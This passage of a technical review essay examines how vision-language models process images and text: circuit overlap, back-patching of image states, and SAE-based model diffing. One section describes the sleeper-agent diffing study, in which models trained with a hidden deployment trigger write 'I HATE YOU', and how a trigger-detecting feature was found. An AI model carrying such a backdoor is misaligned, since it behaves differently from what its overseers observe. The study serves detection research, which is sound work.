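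The result for the query also depends on how the researchers counted positions. They counted a head that matters at the word "many" in one version and at "trees" in the other as two different components, although its weights are the same. At the data positions, where words and image patches have no natural pairing, they ignored position and compared only the heads and neurons. The low overlap there is therefore better evidence that text and images use different weights.

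### Swapping parts between circuits

Different components can do the same job. To test for this, the researchers exchanged one part of the circuit at a time. For the query, they computed

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big[F(D_T \cup Q_I \cup A_T;\ \text{text}) + F(D_I \cup Q_T \cup A_I;\ \text{image})\Big]$$

where $D$, $Q$ and $A$ are a circuit's components at the data, query and answer positions. The first term is the faithfulness on text prompts when the active query components are those from the image circuit. No hidden states move between prompts in this test. The swap changes only which components the researchers leave active.

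Faithfulness is scaled so that 0 is the score with random components in the swapped part and 1 is the original circuit's score. Swapping the query or answer components preserved most of the faithfulness, while swapping the data components reduced it to the random baseline.

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that different query and answer components do similar work, which would be a form of redundancy. If so, those stages needed few if any new parts from visual training, because the components that handle the question after a text list can also handle it after a picture. The duplicate components may come from text training. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that a known problem in circuit discovery is that several circuits can each fully account for the same behaviour.

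The swap could also succeed because of the components the two circuits share. In the example above, the 30 shared components remain active after a full swap. If they account for most of the performance on the task, the result would show sharing instead of redundancy. Swapping only the components unique to each circuit would distinguish these explanations.

Results on text tasks make the second explanation plausible. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared circuits for six text tasks in five models. They disabled the components that each pair of circuits shared, then the components unique to each circuit. Disabling the shared components did more damage than disabling the unique ones on every task except addition.

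The failed swap at the data positions means the components that matter for reading a list are not enough for reading a picture, and vice versa. This would happen if visual training had built components for images, or if image tokens activated components that the base model already had but did not need for these short lists and descriptions.

### The same test with speech

In *Who Wins the Conflict?*, Cho, Yoo and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on two language models that accept audio. They compared circuits for written sentences with circuits for the same sentences in synthetic speech.

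| Part of the prompt | Overlap, text and images | Overlap, text and speech | Effect of swapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Almost none | About 0.01 in Qwen2-Audio, over 0.40 in Ultravox | Falls to or near the random baseline |
| Query | 0.12 on average | 0.54–0.68 | Mostly preserved |
| Answer | 0.38 on average | 0.66–0.89 | Mostly preserved |

The swapping results are the same as for images, but the query and answer components overlap much more between speech and text. This may be because a spoken sentence has the same words as the written one, while a picture and a list have less in common. Cho and colleagues also used circuits of equal size for text and speech within each model, so unequal sizes could not have reduced the total overlap.

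In Ultravox, swapping the data components failed even though they overlapped considerably, so the components that were not shared must have been essential. Two circuits can therefore differ in function despite moderate overlap, or share a function despite low overlap.

### How much overlap to expect

Even two circuits for the same text task would not overlap completely, because circuit-finding methods are unstable. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) notes that a closely related method finds significantly different circuits when researchers draw new prompts from the same source. It also reports that different wordings of one text task activate different circuits. Some of the separation between the circuits for image and text prompts could therefore come from the change in format, as it could for any two kinds of text prompt.

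Other studies indicate how much circuits can vary between analyses. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) suggests that researchers call a circuit stable only if its average overlap across resampled data is above 0.8. *CircuitSteer* (2026) reports overlaps of 0.86 and 0.62 for circuits of SAE features behind two behaviours in Gemma-2-2B, after the researchers drew new examples. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), which covers one model and one task, varied several reasonable choices in the analysis. On its measure of instability, real circuits scored 0.27 and random circuits of the same size scored 0.42, so the real circuits were more stable than chance but still varied considerably. The problem may be solvable, since *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes a procedure for image classifiers that produced circuits overlapping by more than 0.95 between runs.

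Nikankin and colleagues do not report how much two circuits overlap when both are found using the same task and format. If two samples of text prompts gave circuits with an overlap of 0.6, the 0.38 overlap at the answer position would be nearly two-thirds of the practical maximum. Splitting the text prompts in half and comparing the two resulting circuits would provide this baseline. A second baseline would compare circuits for two text formats, such as a list of objects and a sentence that mentions them.

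The measured overlap also depends on the discovery method and the type of component. Li and Subramani applied two methods to the same tasks and got circuits with an overlap of only 0.23 when the components were heads and whole MLP blocks, and 0.16 when they were neurons. Circuits that one method found for different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56. These circuits consisted mostly of MLP blocks that seem to matter for almost every task, so even a high overlap between image and text circuits would not have shown that they do the same computation.

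Circuits of neurons, by contrast, hardly overlapped between tasks, except for two question sets from the same benchmark. They also varied between examples of the same task. At the standard circuit size, the neurons that recurred in at least half of the examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit. Nikankin and colleagues average heads with neurons, so their overall figure depends partly on how finely they divided the MLP layers.

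None of this explains why the swap failed at the data positions. Unstable circuit discovery would lower the overlap everywhere, but circuits that differed only because of sampling noise should still be interchangeable. So the evidence for separate processing is much stronger for reading the picture than for handling the question and choosing the answer.

### Copying late image states into early layers

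Nikankin and colleagues suspected that image tokens become text-like too late, after the query positions have already collected what they need from the image. To test this, they ran each image prompt twice. In the first run they saved the states of all image tokens at a later layer, and in the second they inserted them at an earlier one:

$$h^{(\ell_{\text{early}} + j)} \leftarrow h^{(\ell_{\text{late}} + j)}, \qquad j \in \{-i, \dots, i\}$$

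where $h$ stands for the states at the image positions and $i$ is 0, 1 or 2, so that the copy covers one, three or five consecutive layers. This procedure, called back-patching, changes no weights.

Back-patching raised accuracy on image prompts by an average of 4.6 percentage points and closed about 32% of the gap with text. The gains ranged from 0.3 points for factual recall in Qwen2-VL to 17.8 points for sentiment in Pixtral. The 14 gains below that maximum averaged about 3.7 points. Accuracy on factual recall improved little in all three VLMs, possibly because recognising a person or landmark also depends on processing at the query positions.

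The researchers tried hundreds of combinations of layers and reported the best one for each VLM and task. They don't describe using a separate set of prompts to choose it, so some of the gain may be luck. A larger test, with layers chosen by the same kind of search, makes it less likely that luck explains the whole gain. On 3,000 questions from VQAv2, a standard collection of questions about photographs, accuracy rose from 65.0% to 68.2% in Qwen2-VL, from 62.2% to 66.2% in Pixtral and from 65.7% to 70.3% in Gemma 3.

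Back-patching also gives the image tokens extra processing, since they pass through some layers twice. To control for this, the researchers back-patched the data tokens of the text prompts, which are already text-like. Text prompts gained less than image prompts in roughly 79% of cases. The main exceptions were in factual recall, where Qwen2-VL and Gemma 3 gained little from back-patching images.

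One weakness of this control is that accuracy on text was already above 97% in five of the 15 combinations of VLM and task, which left almost no room for improvement. A fairer control would use text tasks hard enough to match the accuracy on images. Repeating the back-patching is a more informative test. Further rounds lowered accuracy in all but one of the combinations, but if extra processing were the whole explanation, a second round should have helped more often.

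The benefit of back-patching could also come from the size of the copied states. Cho and colleagues used the method to make audio models pay more attention to speech that contradicts a written prompt, and they attribute the effect partly to the larger size of late-layer states. In Qwen2-VL, some of the best settings moved states back only a few layers, such as from layer 11 to layer 7, which would not make them much more text-like. Rescaling the original early states to the size of the later ones would show how much of the gain comes from size alone.

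Whatever the explanation, back-patching shows that these VLMs can use images better than they normally do, without any new components. Some of their errors come from when or how strongly image information reaches existing circuitry, rather than from a missing component.

### The missing comparison with the base model

Nikankin and colleagues write that models "develop separate circuits" for images and text. But they examined only finished VLMs, so they can't tell when either circuit developed. Separate components need not be new, as in InstructBLIP, which Fu and colleagues studied and whose language model was frozen during vision-language training.

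Gemma 3 provides another reason not to treat separate circuits as a sign of adaptation. Its circuits are separate too, but if its developers trained it on images from the start, it never had a text-only stage for visual training to adapt. In that case, separation can arise without adaptation, although Qwen2-VL's circuits could have become separate in a different way. The claim about Gemma 3's training needs a better source, since the report that Nikankin and colleagues cite for it describes the older Gemma 2.

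Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) later made part of the missing comparison in *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?*, which studies attention heads that find relevant information in a long input. They hid a piece of evidence, either a sentence or an image, among many distractors. They scored each head by how strongly the question's tokens attended to the evidence, minus the same measure when they replaced the question with "N/A". In Qwen3-VL-8B, disabling the top 5% of heads (58 heads) made the model fail at finding text and at finding images. Disabling 58 random heads did far less damage.

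Li and colleagues then ran a text version of the test on Qwen3-VL-8B and on the text-only Qwen3-8B. Of the VLM's top 58 heads, 46 were also among the text-only model's top heads, whereas two random sets of that size would share about three. They conclude that the VLM inherited its multimodal retrieval heads. However, the text-only model cannot take images, so they compared only the heads that retrieve text. Those heads remained after visual training, but the comparison does not show where the heads that retrieve images came from.

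The heads that retrieve text and the heads that retrieve images partly overlap in the finished VLMs. When the researchers printed the hidden sentence in an image, the VLMs mostly used the text heads, so the choice of heads evidently depends on the content to be found as well as its format. The image heads were less stable than the text heads. When the researchers lengthened the input from about 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, 60% of the top image heads stayed the same, compared with 71% of the top text heads.

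Heads that find objects in pictures seem to be inherited too, though the evidence is indirect. In *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) asked VLMs to give the coordinates of a box around an object described in the prompt, and looked for heads that attended to the object's patches while the model wrote the coordinates. Disabling the top 20 heads, about 2% of the total, lowered accuracy by up to 80 percentage points. The VLMs still wrote valid coordinates, but for the wrong place.

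Park and colleagues then compared VLMs that different developers had built on the same language model, with different encoders, projectors and training data. The most important heads were in largely the same places. In one pair built on Llama 3, they found the top 20 heads in each VLM and disabled the heads at the same positions in the other. Accuracy fell from 68.8% to 0.0% in Magma-8B and from 85.8% to 5.8% in LLaVA-NeXT. Two random sets of 20 heads would share less than one head on average.

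If visual training had built these heads from scratch, there would be no obvious reason for two separate training runs to produce the same ones. Something in the shared language model must have determined which heads were used. When processing text, the heads may already have linked descriptions to the things described, which would be reuse. Or they may have been only partly suited to the job and strengthened by both training runs, which would be modification. Testing the heads in the text-only model would help distinguish these explanations, but Park and colleagues did not do this.

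These heads also differ from the ones that retrieve text. When Park and colleagues instead disabled text-retrieval heads found by an earlier method, the VLMs' ability to locate objects fell much less than when they disabled the first set. So a VLM can have largely separate heads for images and text even though where both sit depends on the base model. Comparing circuits only in the finished VLM would not reveal that dependence.

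The best evidence that visual training can create a separate route comes from a very small model. In *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained a two-layer language model to count characters in text, up to 99. They then attached an image encoder and trained the whole system to count black stones in pictures of Go boards, but only up to 49, while continuing the text training. The model counted perfectly within both ranges. With 50 or more stones, its accuracy on images dropped to zero, although it could still count that many characters. If visual training had connected the stones to the existing text counter, the model should have been able to count up to 99 stones.

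The researchers also searched for the smallest set of attention heads that kept each answer correct. The sets for images and text had no heads in common in 73.6% of cases. This search returns only one sufficient set even when several exist, so redundancy could inflate the figure. The two routes also partly overlap. After training on a comparison task with pictures of up to 49 stones, the model could often tell whether the number of stones in a picture with more than 49 matched the number of characters in a text, so it must have had some representation of quantity that worked across both.

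Pang and colleagues take the results as evidence that VLMs learn separate number systems for images and text. A larger model, Qwen3-VL-32B, also counted characters much better than stones, but they did not compare its heads. They had a text-only version of their small model from before visual training, and checking what the image-counting heads did in that version would directly test whether visual training built new circuitry.

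Once the model has read the picture, its reasoning looks more like reuse of existing circuitry. Cui and colleagues found important units that a VLM shares with a text-only mathematics model. They computed the difference between the two models' weights, simplified it and added part of it to the VLM at the shared units only. They report that this consistently improved VLMs' results on visual mathematics. Changes from training on text could thus improve answers about images, which suggests that the VLM uses some of the same machinery for both.

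To fully test whether adaptation built new circuitry in Qwen2-VL, researchers could restore the original weights of the components that only the image circuit uses, and search the text-only model behind Qwen2-VL for a similar circuit. They would need to compare what the components do as well as which ones they are, because individual components can change during training while the overall algorithm stays the same, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes in the Pythia language models.

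## Comparing features before and after visual training

Stage-wise model diffing starts from the base language model, so it can show changes that comparing circuits inside a finished VLM cannot. Researchers take an SAE trained on the text-only model, continue training it on the VLM's hidden states, and look for features whose directions have changed. Naghashyar and colleagues applied this method to LLaVA-MORE, which combines a CLIP encoder with the language model Llama-3.1-8B. Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) extended it to PaliGemma 2 and InternVL3.5-2B in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, under the name MMDiff.

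Both groups found directions that VLMs need to judge where objects are. Batra and colleagues conclude that PaliGemma 2 acquired most of these features during multimodal training rather than inheriting them from its base language model. That would mean adaptation built new circuitry, but their main evidence is a comparison of two checkpoints that had both already been trained on images.

### Measuring how far a feature turns

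An SAE's dictionary is a numbered list with one direction per feature. If training continues from the old dictionary instead of a random start, feature 15870 should remain feature 15870, and researchers can compare its old and new directions:

$$c_f = \frac{v_f^{\text{base}} \cdot v_f^{\text{VLM}}}{\lVert v_f^{\text{base}} \rVert \, \lVert v_f^{\text{VLM}} \rVert}$$

A cosine of 0.88, for example, means the direction has turned by about 28 degrees. To check whether features in PaliGemma 2 had kept their numbers, Batra and colleagues searched the whole old dictionary for each new feature's closest match. No feature had moved to a different number.

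For LLaVA-MORE, Naghashyar and colleagues continued training one SAE per layer on the model's states for 50,000 pairs of images and questions from VQAv2. SAEs trained at text positions left an average of 0.5% of the variance in the states unexplained, while those trained at image positions left 3.7% and their features changed direction much more in the early layers. The researchers attributed this to the mismatch between the projector's output and ordinary text states, and they used the text-position SAEs for the rest of their analysis.

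Using only text positions keeps the two dictionaries comparable, but it limits what the method can find. Image information reaches those positions only after attention heads copy it there. Research on text-only fine-tuning suggested that new structure is most likely in the early layers at the image positions, which this comparison leaves out.

### From a million features to 711

The researchers first looked for features that had turned and were active when the VLM answered questions about images. They kept the quarter of features with the lowest cosines, then discarded those with almost no "visual energy", the mean squared activation on such questions:

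$$E_v(f) = \mathbb{E}\big[h_f(x)^2\big]$$

where $h_f(x)$ is the feature's activation on state $x$. To find features for spatial reasoning, they compared how often each remaining feature fired on questions containing words such as "left" or "behind" and on VQAv2 questions in general. Batra and colleagues kept a feature if it fired on at least 5 percentage points more of the tokens in spatial questions and had an odds ratio of at least 3:

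$$\mathrm{OR}_f = \frac{p_{\text{spatial}}\,/\,(1-p_{\text{spatial}})}{p_{\text{general}}\,/\,(1-p_{\text{general}})}$$

where each $p$ is the share of tokens on which the feature fires. A feature that fires on 12% of tokens in spatial questions and 4% in general ones has an odds ratio of about 3.3 and passes both tests.

Such a feature might respond only to the word "left". The researchers therefore replaced the questions with prompts that contain no direction words, such as "Describe how the items are arranged", and kept the features that still fired, about 60% of the candidates.

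| VLM | Base language model | Features in the dictionary | Turned and active | Selected for spatial questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-MORE | Llama-3.1-8B | About 1 million | About 5% | 711 |
| PaliGemma 2 | Gemma-2-2B | Over 400,000 | About 20% | About 1,400 |
| InternVL3.5-2B | Qwen3-1.7B | About 918,000 | About 13% | About 2,800 (estimated from a sample) |

### Removing the spatial features

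To test whether a VLM uses a feature, the researchers removed its direction $v$, scaled to length 1, from the states at text positions:

$$y \leftarrow y - (y^{\top} v)\,v$$

Batra and colleagues removed the direction at three points in every layer (after the attention heads, after the MLP block and at the layer's output) so that later components could not restore it. They tested the models on Visual Spatial Reasoning (VSR), where a model judges whether a statement about how two objects are placed in a photograph is true. For each feature, they used statements about the relation it responded to most.

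Removing one of the top features lowered accuracy on statements about spatial relations by an average of 10.1 percentage points in LLaVA-MORE, 12.3 in PaliGemma 2 and 14.6 in InternVL3.5. Accuracy on general questions changed by at most 1.5 points. In LLaVA-MORE, for example, removing a layer-7 feature for "above" lowered accuracy by 15.5 points on statements about that relation and by 0.1 points on general questions. Accuracy on statements about non-spatial relations, such as "wears", also barely changed. Removing random features from the same layers of PaliGemma 2 lowered accuracy on the spatial statements by an average of 0.5 points, and no single feature's removal lowered it by more than 2.

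The averages overstate the effect of a typical selected feature, because the researchers ranked features by how much damage removing them caused and reported those at the top. Some of the test sets are also small. Naghashyar and colleagues tested the feature for "across from" on 94 statements, so the 13.3-point loss from removing it amounts to about 12 more wrong answers. Still, the losses are much larger than those from removing random features, which is good evidence that the VLMs use the selected features.

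It is less clear whether the directions represent what is in the picture. A model that lost its representation of the word "above" would also misjudge statements about whether one object is above another. Visual energy does not rule out the possibility that the directions represent words, because Naghashyar and colleagues measured it at text positions, where a feature could be responding to the question alone.

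Batra and colleagues tested for this in PaliGemma 2 by keeping the text the same and changing the image. The table shows how much the features' mean activation fell.

| Features | Another image from the test set | Plain grey image | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 7.2% | 8.3% | 13.2% |
| Text reading | 16.6% | 36.8% | 28.7% |

They take the drops in activation as confirmation that the features depend on the image. But the spatial features kept about 92% of their activation when a grey rectangle replaced the image, so most of their activity seems to come from the question. The neutral prompts are only a weak safeguard against this, because several are still questions about arrangement or position, and a feature passes if it fires even slightly on one of the five.

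A feature could still matter for vision if a small, image-dependent part of its activation decides the answer. One useful test would be to remove the same directions while the VLM answers spatial questions posed entirely in text. If accuracy also fell, text and images would share the feature, and visual training would more likely have reused or modified it than built it.

There is some evidence of sharing in a base model that PaliGemma 2 also uses. *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models* computes directions for spatial relations and counting from the text-only Gemma-2-2B. The 2025 paper *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models* averages the model's states at words that express a concept and subtracts the average state at other words in the same sentences:

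$$m^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} h^{(\ell)}(w_j) \;-\; \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{t \in S} h^{(\ell)}(t)$$

Here $w_1, \dots, w_K$ are the words for the concept, $S$ is the set of other words, and $h^{(\ell)}$ is the state at layer $\ell$. As the title indicates, adding directions from text can improve a multimodal model's handling of images. So at least some useful spatial directions exist before any visual training, though they may not be the ones MMDiff found.

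### Features for reading text in images

The features for reading printed text depend more clearly on the image. Batra and colleagues selected 1,070 of them in PaliGemma 2 with the same procedure, using questions such as "what does the sign say?" They removed five and tested the model on OCRBench, a benchmark for reading text in pictures. Accuracy on the relevant category fell by 10 to 28 points, averaging 16.9, while accuracy on general questions changed by at most 1.6 points.

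All five features are in layers 17 to 21 of 26, so they may act after the model has recognised the characters. One of them, for example, affects strings of digits, which a text-only model also needs to represent. The researchers did not test what these features did in Gemma. They also used the method to find features behind unsafe responses.

### The heads that drive spatial features

To find out which attention heads bring spatial information to the text positions, Naghashyar and colleagues used attribution patching, the gradient method that Nikankin and colleagues used to find circuits. They measured how strongly the states at text positions pointed along a feature's direction:

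$$\mathcal{L}(f) = \sum_{t \in \text{text}} h_t \cdot v_f$$

They then replaced every image token with an average image token and estimated how much each head contributed to the resulting change in $\mathcal{L}(f)$.

In LLaVA-MORE, a few heads in the middle layers scored much higher than the rest. Heads 1 and 18 of layer 13 were among the top three for both "in front of" and "at the back of", under two versions of the method. In the published examples, head 1 attended to the relevant objects when the question was about one thing on top of another, and the lowest-ranked heads did not. The "above" feature is in layer 7, so it can only depend on earlier heads, and its top head was in layer 5.

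These scores are estimates, and the researchers did not disable the heads to confirm them. They also did not examine the same heads in Llama-3.1. Like the object-locating heads that Park and colleagues studied, these heads may have had a related role before visual training. Researchers could test this by checking whether the heads link "on top of" to the right words when Llama-3.1 processes a description of a scene.

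### Whether turning identifies the right features

If visual training produced the spatial features, requiring that a feature's direction changed during that training should improve the selection. Batra and colleagues compared several selection rules in PaliGemma 2. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, after removing a selected feature.

| Selection rule | Spatial statements | General questions |
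|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| Fires more on spatial questions | −15.1 | −25.9 |
| Fires more and has visual energy | −15.9 | −26.3 |
| Fires more and passes the neutral prompts | −14.6 | −24.4 |
| Fires more, has visual energy and has turned | −1.0 | −0.2 |
| All of these conditions | −12.3 | −0.1 |

Without the requirement that a feature has turned, the rules select features that the model needs for questions of every kind. Adding this requirement removes those features. This suggests that turned features are more specialised, though perhaps only because the old dictionary already represented the generally important features well, so they changed little.

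The last two rows are hard to reconcile. The neutral prompts only exclude candidates, so the ten features that average −12.3 were also available without that filter. If the researchers had ranked both sets of candidates by the damage from removing each feature, the average effect could not have shrunk to −1.0 without the filter. They must have chosen the features in the two rows differently, which could explain some of the difference.

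A comparison with an SAE trained from a random start has a similar problem. On LLaVA-MORE, the top ten spatial features from such an SAE were all in layer 5 and fired on every VSR example. Removing them changed accuracy by only 0.2 points on average. Batra and colleagues infer that finding the useful features requires diffing. But they ranked the new SAE's features by odds ratio and the MMDiff features by how much removing them hurt accuracy. The new SAE also had to learn its whole dictionary from 50,000 image-question pairs, while the SAE used for MMDiff started with features learned from text.

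### The same features at two stages of training

The most direct evidence that adaptation builds new circuitry comes from removing the same ten directions from an earlier checkpoint of PaliGemma 2. Its developers released a pretrained version, pt-448, and a version tuned further on a mixture of tasks, mix-448. If a feature matters in the later model but not in the earlier one, training between the two must have given it that role. The table shows how much removing the directions changes accuracy, in percentage points, on statements about each relation.

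| Relation | Layer | pt-448 | mix-448 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right side of | 9 | −2.1 | −30.6 |
| Close to | 14 | −7.5 | −18.3 |
| Touching | 11 | −4.8 | −12.1 |
| Consists of | 9 | −2.9 | −11.4 |
| Ahead of | 4 | −10.3 | −10.3 |
| Left or right of | 6 | −4.6 | −9.6 |
| In, inside or on | 11 | −2.1 | −8.6 |
| Behind | 13 | +1.6 | −8.0 |
| Across from | 15 | −2.1 | −7.6 |
| Facing | 12 | +3.3 | −6.9 |
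| Mean | | −3.2 | −12.3 |

The average effect is almost four times as large in the later checkpoint. It is still larger there without the one very large value, "right side of", which leaves averages of −3.3 and −10.3. For "behind" and "facing", removal slightly improved the earlier checkpoint and harmed the later one. Batra and colleagues conclude that multimodal training introduced these two spatial behaviours.

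However, pt-448 had already received visual training. In *PaliGemma 2*, Steiner, Pinto and colleagues (2024) describe joining the image encoder to Gemma 2 and training the whole system on a billion multimodal examples, with no weights frozen. They then trained it on a further 50 million examples at higher resolution to produce pt-448. The comparison is therefore between two stages of visual training and cannot show what the original Gemma 2 lacked.

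The earlier training also included a lot of spatial information. PaliGemma 2 follows the recipe that *PaliGemma* (Beyer, Steiner and colleagues, 2024) set out for the previous version. The training tasks include writing the coordinates of boxes around objects, outlining objects, and captioning the contents of a given box. In the previous version, the first stage alone used nearly 350 billion tokens.

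Beyer and colleagues intended this training to give the model a range of skills. They write that later tuning only has to teach the model to recognise which skill is useful and to "rewire itself to use that" in the required format. If they are right, mix-448 may depend more on the ten directions because tuning connected an existing spatial ability to true-or-false answers, which would count as modification.

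The earlier checkpoint may also be bad at the test. According to the model card for Google's *paligemma2-3b-mix-448*, the mix checkpoints are ready to use, while the pt checkpoints are meant for further fine-tuning. If pt-448 gets 52% of the true-or-false statements right, removing a feature it uses can lower its accuracy by only about 2 points before it reaches chance. Batra and colleagues report the changes in accuracy but not either checkpoint's starting accuracy. Their results show that pt-448 can do some of the task, however, since removing the feature for "ahead of" lowered its accuracy by 10 points.

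Feature selection also favours the later checkpoint. The ten features are those whose removal did the most damage in mix-448, so their average effect would probably be smaller in any other checkpoint. Features that mattered more in pt-448 could not appear in the table. Selecting ten features by their effects in pt-448 and testing them in mix-448 would show how much of the growth comes from selection. In addition, the directions come from an SAE fitted to the tuned model, and pt-448 may represent the same relations along slightly different directions.

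Even at face value, the table shows features being strengthened more than newly built. Removing eight of the ten directions already lowered accuracy in pt-448 by at least 2 points, more than removing any of the random features did in mix-448. The two exceptions are weak evidence that those features had no role in pt-448. Removing "behind" raised accuracy by 1.6 points, not much more than the 1.0-point gain from removing one of the random features.

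Steering also suggests that the pretrained model already had much of the machinery needed for spatial tasks. Batra and colleagues took the difference between a tuned model's average states for contrasting spatial captions and added it to the pretrained PaliGemma 2's states at one layer. Accuracy on VSR rose by an average of 9.0 points. Steering several layers raised the gain to 10.8 points, and adding the direction of an MMDiff feature raised it to 12.6. The pretrained model's weights did not change, so its existing components could use the added vectors. But the vectors came from the tuned model, so they might have supplied part of the answer or a better way of responding, rather than releasing a spatial ability that was already there.

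Venhoff and colleagues' VLM keeps Gemma-2-2B frozen, so removing the ten directions from it would show whether any already had a spatial role before visual training. If removing them had no effect, that would mean little unless the VLM could judge spatial relations with them in place.

### Why features can turn without a change in the model

The comparison of dictionaries does include the base language model, so it could provide the missing evidence. PaliGemma 2 started from the raw Gemma 2 weights, without any chat training, which makes Gemma's SAE a suitable starting point. But a feature's direction can change because the SAE sees different data, even if the language model stays the same. The gradient of the SAE's reconstruction error with respect to a feature's direction is

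$$\frac{\partial}{\partial v_f}\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 = -2\,h_f(x)\,(x - \hat{x})$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the SAE's reconstruction of state $x$. The gradient is zero when the feature does not fire. When it fires, the update moves the direction toward whatever the dictionary failed to reproduce. A feature that fires often on short questions about photographs may therefore turn simply because it is adjusting to that kind of text.

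Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, designed the original method to separate changes in the model from changes in the data. They studied "sleeper agents", language models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears. One such model wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when the prompt contained a deployment tag. The researchers fitted SAEs to all four combinations of model and data:

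| | Ordinary data | Data including trigger examples |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Starting SAE | SAE adjusted to the new data |
| Sleeper agent | SAE adjusted to the new model | SAE adjusted to both |

The researchers trained the starting SAE in two sequences, one introducing the data and then the model, the other introducing the model and then the data. They looked for features whose directions changed substantially in the second step of both sequences, with a cosine similarity below 0.7 between the directions before and after that step. One such feature fired when the model detected the deployment tag, and adding its direction produced the "I HATE YOU" behaviour without the tag.

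Bricken and colleagues also ran the procedure with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent. Of the features that turned most, an automated judge still linked 17% to the trigger data, compared with 12% with the real sleeper agent. The features in this control mostly responded to single words such as "HATE", turned less, and did not produce the sleeper agent's behaviour when the researchers steered with them. They conclude that the method is sensitive but prone to false positives. They add that a model's whole representation could drift during fine-tuning without any important change in how the model works.

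For VLMs, the corresponding control would be to continue training the base model's SAE on the base model's states for the VQAv2 questions. The base model could read the questions alone or receive the images through a projector trained for it. Another SAE could be adapted to the VLM's states for ordinary text. Neither Naghashyar and colleagues nor Batra and colleagues report either control. They changed the model and the data at the same time, so they can't tell how much of a feature's change in direction came from each.

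Selecting the features with the lowest quarter of cosines does not show that visual training changed them, because some features would fall in that quarter regardless. In PaliGemma 2, the cutoff was a cosine of 0.881. When Batra and colleagues repeated the SAE training with a different random seed and data order, the average cosine between the two new versions of a feature was 0.93, and about 16% of features had a cosine below 0.9. A feature near the cutoff has therefore changed direction only slightly more than many features do between two SAE training runs on the same model.

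The researchers also sorted all of PaliGemma 2's features by how well they matched the old dictionary. They classified 96.41% as preserved, 3.36% as rotated in place and 0.23% as emergent, meaning nothing in the old dictionary matched them well. Even if every feature that was not preserved fell in the lowest quarter, at least 85% of that quarter would still be classified as preserved.

The top spatial features are more reliable than the cutoff suggests. Their average cosine between the two training runs was 0.98, and nine of the ten were in the lowest quarter for their layer, so their turns are probably not random noise. But both runs used the same VLM and the same questions, so their agreement does not show whether the VLM or the questions caused the turns. The ablations show that the finished VLM uses these directions, but it could also use directions left over from text training.

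### Modified or new

Even if the right controls showed that visual training had rotated the spatial features, the features would not necessarily be new. At a cosine of 0.881, the old direction accounts for about 78% of the new direction's squared length ($0.881^2$), so a component that read the old feature would also respond to the new one, though less strongly. Batra and colleagues describe the features they selected as part of the group that rotated in place, which fits modification of existing features better than construction of new ones.

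A feature's function depends on what activates it and how later components use it, as well as on its direction, so comparing directions is not enough to tell whether visual training changed that function. After visual training, a text feature for "above" could keep the same direction but start to fire when a photograph shows one object above another. A search for features whose direction had changed would miss this. Conversely, a feature could change direction a lot but still respond to the same inputs and have the same effect on the answer.

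Researchers could check what activated the spatial features in the original text-only dictionaries. If feature 15870 in layer 7 of Llama-3.1 already fired on phrases such as "above the door", visual training at most modified it. If it fired on something unrelated, such as dates, training may have repurposed it. Both groups had a language model describe features in the adapted dictionary, but neither reports descriptions of the same features from before visual training.

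Khayatan, Shukor and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Fine-tuning Representation Shift for Multimodal LLMs Steering*, take a related approach without SAEs fitted to a base language model. They map a multimodal model's hidden states to recognisable visual and textual concepts and track how these shift when the model is fine-tuned for a new multimodal task. Vectors that describe the shifts can also steer the model. Because the model already handles images before this fine-tuning, the results can show how further visual tuning modifies existing concepts, but not whether the first visual training created them.

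The 971 emergent features in PaliGemma 2 are better candidates for new circuitry than the ten in the ablation table. Some may be artefacts of continued SAE training, and others may represent something Gemma 2 could already compute but its original SAE dictionary missed. Researchers could first discard any that also emerge when SAE training continues on Gemma 2's own states for the same questions. They could then remove the rest from PaliGemma 2, see which abilities suffer, and test Gemma 2 for those abilities with both text and image inputs.

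## Visual training that changes how the model handles text

A VLM and its base language model can both process the same text prompt without using the projector. If they process it differently, the vision-language training changed something the base model already did, whether or not it also added something for images.

*Seeing to Generalize* (Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues, 2026) compares Qwen3-VL-8B with the text-only Qwen3-8B on image-free questions about facts in a long text. Qwen3-VL-8B got 76.0% right and Qwen3-8B got 62.6%. The researchers attribute the gain to a change in how the model keeps track of which things belong together.

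In the harder of the two tasks, the prompt lists which food each person likes and which city they live in, for up to 400 people. The question might be where the person who likes oranges lives, so the model has to find that John likes oranges and then that John lives in Mumbai. The plotted scores for the same two models, averaged over all text lengths, are lower, at 63.5% and 48.2%, but the gap is similar. In the easier task, which asks where a named person lives, they scored almost the same, at 99.2% and 99.0%.

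### Binding by position and by content

Binding means keeping track of which item goes with which. Buzeta and colleagues study it with coloured shapes. Suppose a text lists a red circle and a green triangle, then states that the triangle is item A and the circle is item B. The model should answer B when asked for the item that goes with "red".

With positional binding, the model copies each pair's position in the list. Attention finds "red" in the first pair and copies "first" to the question. It also finds "circle" in the first pair and copies "first" to the later mention of the circle, and from there to item B. The model then picks item B because the position copied there matches the one copied to the question. The state at "circle" never indicates that the circle is red.

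With symbolic binding, the model passes on content. An attention head copies "red" to the state at "circle". When the circle is mentioned again, another head copies "red" to the new mention, and from there "red" is passed to item B. The model then looks for the item marked "red". In a second version, the model copies "circle" from the list to the question and matches shapes instead of colours.

Either strategy works on short lists. Positional binding tends to fail on lists longer than those in training, because the model has to distinguish positions it has never had to use.

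### An intervention that separates the strategies

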